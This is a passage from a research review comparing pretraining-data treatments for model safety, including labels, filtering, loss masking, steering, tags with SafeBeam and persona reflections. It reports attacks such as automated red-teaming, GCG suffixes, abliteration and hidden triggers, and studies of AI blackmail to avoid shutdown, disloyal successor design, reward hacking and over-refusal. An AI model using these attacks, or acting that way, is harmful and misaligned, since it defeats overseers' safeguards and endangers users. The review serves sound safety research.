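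Finally, Korbak and colleagues tested the training methods against a simulated attacker. A language model wrote prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, and the most successful ones served as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, conditional training and filtering were generally the most resistant. On toxicity, however, unlikelihood was by far the most resistant. The attacker's worst prompts produced average toxicity scores of 0.96 against plain imitation, 0.16 against conditional training and 0.008 against unlikelihood. But the unlikelihood model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, and it was the least resistant on personal data.

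Average scores can also hide bad cases. On personal data, the most effective prompt against the conditional model was a list of made-up email addresses, which drew out 0.058 detected items per character, compared with 0.036 for the most effective prompt against plain imitation. The attacker kept making progress against every treatment, and scores were still rising in the tenth round.

Labels may have outperformed filtering partly because they applied to single sentences, while the filter removed whole documents. A sentence-level filter would have kept the civil sentences in a rude document. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023), which also studied labels, found that scale matters. Removing toxic documents reduced its measure of toxicity by 4.6%, while replacing toxic passages with harmless ones reduced it by 16%.

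### Early and late labels

Adding labels throughout pretraining requires scoring the whole dataset in advance, so it would be convenient if adding them only in the last part of training worked just as well. Korbak and colleagues tested this by training models normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data, then switching to conditional training for the rest.

Labels worked better the earlier in training they began. On personal data, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. There was also a clear gap on toxicity. The difference was larger under attack. On personal data, the attacker needed ten rounds to make the model with labels throughout behave as badly as a late-labeled model did after one round.

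The experiment doesn't separate the timing of the labels from their number, because a model that gets them late also sees fewer of them. New markers also disrupt a model that has never seen them. Korbak and colleagues found that both behavior and ability got worse over the first 100 million tokens, which is nearly a third of the last tenth of training. But a tenth of the data is already far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning, so labels added only during fine-tuning might do even worse.

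A later experiment on larger models had more mixed results. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports on models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, with safety data, including tags on harmful text, introduced at the start or after 20% or 60% of training. Starting immediately generally worked best when the tags were used during generation to drop continuations that seemed likely to lead to a harm tag. Starting later was often safer with ordinary sampling, which ignores the tags. Conditional training always uses its labels during generation, so it resembles the case where starting early helped. But the comparison is loose, because Sam and colleagues added rewritten text and examples of refusals along with the tags, and the models that received safety data later had first trained on safe text instead of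 an unlabeled mixture.

### Tests on larger models

A model with 124 million parameters is tiny, so the ranking needs supporting evidence from larger models. Later studies have tested parts of the ranking, and the results mostly favor labels.

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared labeling with filtering on models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. To label a passage of about 2,000 tokens, they put an ordinary sentence in front of it, such as one stating that the following post is not toxic. They labeled most of the clearly toxic and clearly harmless passages and left about 65% of the data unlabeled. They then measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic.

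Averaged over the smaller models, labels reduced this chance by 61% and filtering reduced it by 17%. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%, so the advantage of labels didn't shrink with model size, at least up to that point. But the filter was mild, replacing only the 4% of passages that a classifier rated at least 50% likely to be toxic. Stricter filters did better in a small model, but still not as well as labels.

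Labels reduced toxicity more when the prompt included a sentence asking for non-toxic text. Without that sentence, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, and the labeled models did worse than models trained on filtered data.

Coarse labels worked better than exact ones in the smallest model. Labeling examples with a score of either 0.1 or 0.5 reduced toxicity by 36%, while using exact scores to two decimal places reduced it by only 7%. Each exact score may appear too rarely for a small model to learn what it means.

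Hu and colleagues found much the same order when fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 gave the conditional version an average rating of 7.06, a full point higher than the filtered version. PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, scored 7.02 but needed about eleven times as much computing power. Human judges also rated the conditional version the most helpful and the reward-weighted version the least.

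The largest experiments label text by quality. For *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents for expertise, accuracy and similar qualities, then put each grade in front of its document. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch this way averaged 48.7 on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge, compared with 43.1 for a model trained without labels. Labels also helped 12-billion-parameter models when introduced after 12 or 18 trillion tokens of training. In some tests, training with labels needed 2.8 times less computation to reach the same performance, including the computation used for grading.

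These results support the idea that a model can learn from mediocre text without imitating it later. They provide less evidence on whether labels work better than filtering, because the main comparisons are with plain training. They also may not apply to harmful text, since a badly explained proof is a different problem from an insult or instructions for making a weapon.

For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2, a large Google model from 2023, whose developers reported good results after adding markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data. But none of these larger studies repeats the full comparison, since they all omit unlikelihood and advantage weighting, and none tests whether labels can keep hazardous knowledge contained.

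### The bad mode stays in the model

The most serious objection to labels is that the model still learns the harmful behavior, and anyone who can supply the bad label can trigger it. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label would make the model write toxic text.

Hu and colleagues show how much a label can change a model's output. When they asked for advice on time management with a score of 5.0, the model gave a useful list, but with a score of −5.0 it responded with a garbled request for Python code.

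A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the bad marker, as Korbak and colleagues did. But the block is a setting in the software that generates the text, not part of the model, so someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the block and insert the marker without further training. The marker may even make the model more useful for causing harm than an untreated one, because the model learns to associate bad behavior with it. In the red-light example, the bad label raised the chance of a violation from 10% to 67%.

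How much a hidden harmful mode matters depends on the harm. Insults are easy to get from other models or from people, so a mode that produces them adds little danger. Filtering has a clear advantage for hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford estimate that it set their largest models back on the removed subject as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have. A label causes no such setback, and could even make the knowledge easier to find.

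An attacker may not need the marker either. Even when harmful examples are unlabeled, a model can treat another feature of the text, such as its subject, as if it were a label. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes. In one version, all the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poisonous ingredients, and no others did. The model then gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

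A model trained on insecure computer code mixed with harmless conversations gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rate rose to 25%. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have thought the model was safe.

An attempt to confine bad behavior to a new marker ran into the same problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems misbehave only in that mode. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice, with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the explanatory documents. But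 when the prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary English, the rate rose to 51%. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised it, to 38% and 43%.

The containment also didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one. In a 120-billion-parameter model, 1.8 billion tokens of explanatory documents worked less well than 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues also found the containment no better overall than inoculation prompting, a simpler method in which prompts explicitly request the bad behavior during fine-tuning.

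Neither study tested conditional pretraining as Korbak and colleagues practiced it. The models in both studies learned bad behavior in a short fine-tuning stage and had no marker for good behavior. A marker repeated across billions of sentences may separate the two more reliably. Still, the leaks show that developers can't assume only the exact token will trigger the bad behavior, so they should test a labeled model with the bad marker and with text that resembles the bad examples.

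One possible remedy is to move the label out of the text. Castillo and colleagues built a model of about 3 billion parameters with a separate channel for 844 labels, which describe the content of the coming text. The part of the model that writes text can read this channel but can't change it, so a prompt can't directly overwrite the label. Under an automated search for prompts that would cancel a label, the label kept 92% of its effect. In two stronger models that received the same instruction in their ordinary prompts, the instruction kept only 26% and 19% of its effect. An older model fine-tuned to follow such instructions is a fairer comparison. Its instruction kept 85% of its effect under the same search, but at most 42% under a stronger attack that optimized the input numerically. The separate channel kept at least 81% under the stronger attack.

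This protection doesn't extend to open weights, because anyone with a copy of the weights can alter the model's internal activity, and attacks of that kind weakened the labels about as much as they weakened other methods of control. Labeling also takes a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labeling enough text for a single pass over fresh data would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. A plain good-or-bad classifier needs far less, but it can only mark the kinds of harm that the developer thought of before training began.

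## Must a model see harm to recognize it?

Conditional training keeps harmful text in the data because the text also contains useful material. Critics of filtering also want to keep it because models may need it to learn to recognize harm. A content moderation system has to recognize abuse, and an assistant has to recognize a dangerous request before it can decline. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that models trained only on clean text are poorly prepared for such tasks.

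Defenders of filtering reply that some knowledge is itself dangerous, which is the premise of *Deep Ignorance*. They argue that a model without that knowledge is safer whether or not it recognizes a dangerous request. But this argument applies only to hazardous knowledge, not to harmful conduct.

Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers fit to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. If a probe can separate toxic passages from harmless ones, the model represents the difference in some form, even if it doesn't act on it. However, the probe itself learns from labeled toxic examples. It therefore tests whether pretraining gave the model a useful representation of toxicity, and can't show how well a model would recognize toxicity if no stage of training included toxic text.

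### Adding 4chan to clean text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on mixtures of C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages) and 4chan (an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse). It kept the amount of C4 constant so that any damage from 4chan couldn't be due to a loss of clean text. It raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

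The models became better at classifying passages as toxic or non-toxic as the share of 4chan in their training data rose. The researchers also fitted probes to each model's attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier parts of a text. The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan than in the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This small gain suggests that exposure improved a representation the clean model already had. The difference was clearer among the best heads, since the 4chan model had more with high accuracy.

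The models trained on more 4chan wrote more toxic text by default, but less toxic text than the others when the researchers used activation steering. This method finds the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations the opposite way while the model writes. The researchers steered the 30 best heads at three strengths and also tried other ways of reducing toxicity. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

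| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
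| Fine-tuning on preferences (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because medium and strong steering damaged its predictions more than the clean model's. But even weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and at a much lower loss. The advantage was less consistent on a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts, where strong steering of the clean model gave a lower toxicity (13.3) than medium steering of the 4chan model (14.3) at nearly the same loss.

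Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then began to climb again, although it stayed below the clean model's level. The researchers expect the best share to differ for other models and advise developers to find it by experiment.

The benefit also depends on what the developer does after pretraining. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, worked much better on the 4chan model than on the clean one, but exposure to 4chan improved the results of fine-tuning on good answers by less than two points. Without later training to reduce toxicity, adding 4chan data makes the model more toxic.

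### Why a rare concept is hard to isolate

The proposed explanation starts from the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in. Suppose each concept *i* has a direction *v*<sub>i</sub> of length one in the space of activations. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

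Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, and *N* greater than *M*, the entanglement can't be zero for every concept. The largest value is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

For example, when three concepts are represented as directions in a plane, the largest overlap between any two is at least 0.5, and it is exactly 0.5 when the directions are evenly spread. Separating some of the concepts further moves others closer together.

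Steering against one concept also changes other concepts whose directions overlap with it. Pushing the activations a distance *s* against direction *v*<sub>i</sub> changes the amount of concept *j* by −*s*(*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>). If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with bluntness, a push of 10 units against toxicity also removes 8 units of bluntness, compared with 2 units if the overlap is 0.2. A developer can therefore push harder against a concept that overlaps little with others before the model's other abilities get worse.

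The researchers tested how the amount of data affects entanglement by training a toy model with four dimensions on 12 kinds of sequence from three sources. When one source supplied much less data than the others, the directions for its sequences were highly entangled. As that source's share grew, their entanglement fell to about 0.8, the average for the other sequences. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity in a direction shared with unrelated concepts, and more examples may give toxicity its own direction.

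The probe results fit this account, but they are indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't measure entanglement in the Olmo models. The account also doesn't explain why the benefit shrinks above 10%. Perhaps the tendency to write toxic text eventually grows faster than the ability to suppress it.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues tried to get the better recognition without the extra toxicity. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), keeps toxic tokens in the context but either masks their loss or applies an unlikelihood penalty to them, depending on the version.

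Suppose someone on a forum insults a woman, and the next person replies, "Don't talk to her like that." Loss masking never trains the model to write the insult. But the model can predict the reply better if it represents the previous sentence as an insult to a woman. When it predicts the reply badly, training adjusts how it represents the insult as well as how it writes the reply. The representation of the insult improves only in ways that help the model predict harmless text, so the model learns little about the insult if nobody reacts to it or if the only replies are insults too.

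To test this, Wang and colleagues took an Olmo model of the same size near the end of its pretraining. They replaced part of the last 4 billion training tokens with about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed the original toxicity filter. Most of this text wasn't clearly toxic. A classifier rated it sentence by sentence and labeled 97 million tokens harmless, 81 million possibly toxic and 34 million definitely toxic.

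The masked version skipped the loss on both toxic groups. The penalty version penalized only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalizing the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse. The penalty had the same weakness in the red-light example.

| Training | Toxicity of the model's text | Recognition of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, no added Reddit text | Lowest | Worst |
| Harmless Reddit sentences only | Far below ordinary training | No better than the original |
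| All Reddit sentences, ordinary training | Highest by far | Better than the original |
| All Reddit sentences, loss masking or penalty | Far below ordinary training | Best |

The model in the second row is the most informative control. Like the masked model, it learned to predict harmless Reddit sentences, but it never saw the toxic sentences around them. It recognized toxicity no better than the original model, so the masked model's gain must have come from seeing the toxic text rather than from training on Reddit text in general. When Wang and colleagues increased the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in shorter runs, the masked model's recognition kept improving, and its own toxicity rose much less than under ordinary training.

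The penalty version predicted new, harmless Reddit text worse than the masked version did, with a perplexity of 17.91 compared with 17.14. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. This is plausible because the penalized words appeared in the same threads, and often in the same grammar, as the harmless ones. But the two versions did equally well on the ordinary pretraining text, and the penalty version still predicted Reddit better than the original model, whose perplexity was 18.78.

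A second experiment suggests that masking is a poor way to handle hazardous knowledge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. The model then used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. But it answered 20.8% of the questions about the authors completely correctly, compared with 3.5% before fine-tuning and 28.2% after ordinary training. A developer who masked a pathogen's name but trained on the surrounding text could likewise teach the model a good deal about the pathogen.

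Recognizing harm and producing it are also partly separate in finished models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing a tiny share of the parameters from several models greatly reduced their harmful answers but left them able to recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. Those models had already had safety training, so the result doesn't show that models can learn to recognize harm without exposure to harmful examples.

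### Recognizing an unfamiliar subject

Recognizing a subject seems to require much less exposure than recognizing toxicity. Rathi and Radford fitted probes to the models they had trained without medical text. These probes distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model did, and the gap closed as the models grew.

They also trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones, and removing medical tokens from the training data made this easier. The filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions.

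Rathi and Radford think a filtered model can pick out a question about catheters because such words are rare in its training data. A hostile sentence made of common words, like "people like you never learn", lacks that clue, so their result can be consistent with the 4chan experiment.

The same explanation implies that filtered models will make only coarse distinctions, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models did have trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without virology might likewise learn to decline every question about viruses but have difficulty distinguishing questions about vaccines from questions about weapons.

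Whether a model refuses sensibly also depends on how the developer filters. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### What models read about AI

A model may also need to recognize bad conduct in itself. Much of what it learns about how AI systems behave comes from human writing, including science fiction about machines that turn against their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse.

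The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered model, they used a list of terms to flag text related to AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other text. For other models, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly.

Each test question stated that the model was an AI and gave it two actions to choose between. In one question, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or to be secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Random choices would be misaligned (contrary to what the developers intend) 50% of the time. The table shows how often the models made the misaligned choice, before and after the same fine-tuning. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

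| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about bad conduct | 51% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about good conduct | 9% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus documents about good conduct | 4% | 7% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices, which supports the worry that models imitate what they read about AI. Adding artificial documents with good examples worked far better and didn't require a filter. These documents covered the same scenarios as the test questions, which could have made the test too easy. But on 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, adding them still lowered the rate of misaligned choices before fine-tuning from 40% to 6%, while filtering alone lowered it to 22%.

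One objection to filtering text about AI is that it also removes text explaining which AI conduct is bad. In reward hacking, for example, a model gets a high score without doing the task, such as by altering the tests that check its code. A model trained without text about reward hacking may be less likely to try it. But if it finds such a method by chance during reinforcement learning and is rewarded, it won't have seen text describing this as cheating. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, so their results don't settle this objection.

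Two of their other findings give it some support. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model's answers to personality questions, such as how to answer a user who wants to ruin a rival's business, were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's. They were also worse on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. But the filter was very broad. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, for example, so the model may have lacked information about AI in general, not just criticism of bad conduct.

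The model in the third row of the table, which had read extra documents about bad AI conduct, made the most misaligned choices before fine-tuning but fewer than the filtered model afterwards. As with 4chan, exposure may have given the later training a clearer target. But the effect depended on timing. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate of misaligned choices after fine-tuning was about 42%. They trained each model only once and found some of these dynamics hard to explain, so the results are a reason to run more experiments rather than to add bad examples.

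Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Like knowledge of dangerous biology, this information is itself a risk, because it could help a model work out when someone is watching.

### Can discussion of harm replace examples of it?

Many of the documents about good conduct describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they identify the harmful action without giving the model a bad example to imitate. The last row of the table therefore tests fairly directly whether discussion can replace examples. The model in that row had seen almost no natural text about AI misbehaving, yet it made the misaligned choice only 4% of the time before fine-tuning. Discussion was evidently enough for the model to choose between two described actions, but the test didn't require it to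 notice a harmful option that nobody had pointed out.

Later work at Anthropic also suggests that explanations matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Claude models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

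In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They think Claude had probably already learned from science fiction how badly an AI can behave. The results therefore show that discussion can correct the effects of bad examples, but not that it can replace them.

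The evidence on harmful text in general is weaker. Sam and colleagues used rewritten web passages that explained why the original material was harmful. Introducing their safety data earlier in pretraining made it slightly easier for a probe to separate safe text from harmful text, and the improvement was larger when they also tagged unsafe passages. Before fine-tuning, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling, which is consistent with the view that a model should be trained on some text about harm.

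Discussion is least likely to be enough for abusive language, because the model has so much vocabulary to learn. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compared systems trained to rewrite rude text politely. Those trained on insults invented by language models did worse than those trained on human-annotated data, mainly because the language models repeated a narrow set of insults, while the human data contained 390 different ones. An essay about why insults hurt would probably contain even fewer than the language models produced. A developer building a moderation system therefore has good reason to use real examples, and loss masking lets the model read them with much less risk that it will learn to write them.

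## Which treatment holds up under attack and further training?

A model that refuses harmful requests when its developers finish training it may stop after someone fine-tunes it for another purpose or finds a working jailbreak. Filtering dangerous biology from the training data left a gap in a model's knowledge that thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning did not close. Filtering out harmful text more broadly has worked much less well in tests of refusal, and in one experiment it made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

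### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

That experiment comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models to compare raw web data with several safer mixtures. Two classifiers scored each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers used the higher score to miss fewer harmful documents.

Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite the harmful documents instead of only deleting them. Documents scored 1 to 3 became texts that explain the danger or the history. For example, a web page that displayed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. The model also turned these dialogues into short articles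 with a moral lesson, which Maini and colleagues call moral education. The rewritten documents alone came to about 100 billion tokens.

Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests. The tuning data included examples of refusals. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of harmless school math problems, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

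| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% |

The preprint's text gives 20.0% for the last row, but two of its charts give 23.0%. By either figure, moral education made the smallest difference of the three additions, although the text reports its gain as the largest. Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points, and refusals lowered it by another 8.5.

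Maini and colleagues explain the second row by saying that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but five points is a small difference between two training runs, and chance could account for part of it. The table also doesn't show whether deleting the raw harmful text contributed to the final 23.0%, because the researchers didn't train a model on the raw data plus refusals and rewritten documents.

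### Tags and tag-avoiding decoding

The lowest rates came from combining these data with a tag. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in harmful passages. The tags made up 5% of a passage's length, and safe passages had none. A model that learns this pattern expects a tag more strongly when the text so far looks harmful. If *h* is that text and the model's predictions are accurate, then roughly

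$$p(\text{tag} \mid h) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{harmful} \mid h).$$

A tag probability of 2% would therefore correspond to a 40% chance that the passage is harmful.

The decoding method, SafeBeam, uses this estimate in a version of beam search, which develops several possible continuations side by side instead of only one. At each step, SafeBeam extends every continuation by a token and checks how likely the tag would be as the next token. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

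Suppose four continuations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and tag probabilities of 3%, 0.2%, 2% and 0.1%. SafeBeam drops the first and third, even though the first is the most likely, and continues from the other two. It always keeps the safer half of the continuations the model proposes, but all of these may still be unsafe.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After mathematics |
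|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewritten text, refusals and moral education | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| The same data with tags and SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The first column comes from a different test, in which the models continued harmful text rather than answering requests. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version by Maini and colleagues gives 8.4% for the last figure.

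A test straight after instruction tuning can mislead, since all three models looked nearly perfect at that point (middle column). The rate in the safety-pretrained models later increased, from 0.7% to 23.0% without SafeBeam, though Maini and colleagues call the increase marginal. Better pretraining data slowed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it.

Tags also worked better when they were introduced in pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times as high. This agrees with the earlier finding on conditional training that labels work better the sooner they start.

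Anyone with the weights can switch off SafeBeam, just as they can switch off a block on a bad marker, so 23.0% is the more relevant figure for an open-weight model.

### Safety by starting time

Sam and colleagues introduced these data and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining and found that the best starting time depended on the decoding method and the test.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
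|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimized suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The last row covers GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to the end of a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until the model is more likely to comply. Using tags from the start of training gave SafeBeam its best results on ordinary harmful requests, but not against these suffixes. A developer who tested only ordinary requests would therefore choose a different schedule from one who expected optimized attacks.

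Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language, while SafeBeam needs a long time to learn a reliable tag. Starting earlier also means more safety data in total, so the experiment changes both timing and quantity. But safety didn't rise steadily with quantity, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

Starting early didn't reduce general ability. The average score over seven tests was 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for safe text throughout. Most of the gap between the 0% start and safe text throughout comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which they scored 12.7% and 6.0%. Rewritten documents may have restored facts that the filter had removed, but the extra synthetic text could also have helped in other ways.

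These results support *Safety Pretraining* but aren't independent confirmation, because all five researchers had also worked on that study and reused its data and model size.

### Reflections inside harmful documents

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a separate team (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way of annotating harmful text on larger models. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They marked a document as harmful if a classifier released by Maini and colleagues scored it 3 or higher. These documents made up 5.5% of the tokens.

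One model trained on all the data in the ordinary way. A second, called "filtered", kept the harmful documents in its training batches but skipped the loss on all their tokens. A model can still learn from masked text when harmless replies follow it, but here each harmful document had its own training window with nothing else to predict, so masking it had the same effect as deleting it.

The other models trained on the harmful documents at full weight, together with short reflections on them. A language model wrote the reflections in the first person, guided by a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and harm. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and each appeared at a random point in its document after a special marker. The same marker later introduced the model's own answers, so that the model would connect the values in the reflections with its role as an assistant. The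 researchers also added reflections to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the model would not connect moral judgment only with harmful subjects. The reflections added only about 0.55% to the training text.

Including reflections throughout pretraining improved the model's choices. On 678 questions with four possible actions, only one of which complied with the constitution, the model scored 66.7%, compared with 55.2% for plain training and 25% for guessing. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, it chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the plain model. Reflections introduced only in the final stage of pretraining gave no such improvement on the dilemmas.

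The order was different for jailbreaks. All the models with reflections resisted them better than the plain and filtered models did, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. The model trained with reflections both throughout and at the end had an average attack success rate of 12% over eight tests. Most of these tests counted an attack as successful if any of five answers was harmful.

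The 12% rate depended heavily on the fine-tuning answers, which were written in the style of the reflections. When the same pretrained model was fine-tuned on the original answers to the same prompts, the rate was 39%. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters, the five ways of pretraining gave rates between 13.9% and 19.4% after fine-tuning on reflection-style answers, and between 35.1% and 43.7% after fine-tuning on the original answers. Changing the fine-tuning answers therefore changed the rate by at least 15 points, while changing the pretraining treatment changed it by less than 10.

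### How much harm did the filter do?

The evidence that filtering made these models worse is weak. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in an earlier post also called *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reported that the filtered 1.7-billion-parameter model was as vulnerable to jailbreaks as the plain one, or slightly more so. When a reader asked whether this was noise, the researchers agreed that some of the error ranges overlapped and concluded only that filtering had brought no clear benefit. On the constitution questions, the small filtered model scored slightly higher than the plain one (30% against 26%), although both scores were close to what guessing would give.

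The same reader suggested that the filter might be inaccurate, and a later audit showed that it was. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 score 975 documents that the classifier had placed in the most severe category. Claude put only 2.7% of them in that category and rated 61% as harmless. The wrongly flagged documents included spam, source code, internet domain records and safety data sheets for chemicals. Most of the text removed from the filtered model's training data was therefore not very harmful, which makes the experiment a poor test of removing harmful text. *Safety Pretraining* may have had a similar problem, since it used the higher of two scores, which tends to flag more harmless text.

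To separate reading about harm from learning to write it, another variant trained the model only on the reflections and used the surrounding harmful documents as context. This model resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the plain model but did hardly better on the constitution questions. This suggests that full training on the harmful text helped, but the researchers ran the test only at the smaller size, where even the best model scored 37%.

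Rewriting also has weaknesses. Minder and colleagues tested the model that Maini and colleagues had released, and it refused 33.2% of harmless requests that merely sounded sensitive. Their own small models refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they gave the rewritten-data model their own fine-tuning, its refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3% but its attack success rate rose, so some of its apparent safety had come from refusing too much. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem in their own test of 300 harmless requests, so the measured rate of over-refusal depends on the test questions and the fine-tuning.

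The released model was also comparatively weak against harmful requests rephrased persuasively, often as educational questions. In their earlier post, Minder and colleagues suggest that rewriting harmful text as lessons may teach a model to answer harmful questions that look like lessons. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is a reason to include such attacks when evaluating a model trained on rewritten text.

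### Attacks that erased the gains

Minder and colleagues also tried to break the link between the reflections and the assistant's behavior. In one attack, called abliteration, they compared the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The average difference gave a direction associated with refusal, and they altered the weights so the model could no longer use it. In another, they left the weights unchanged but replaced the model's usual chat format with a plain transcript of questions and answers.

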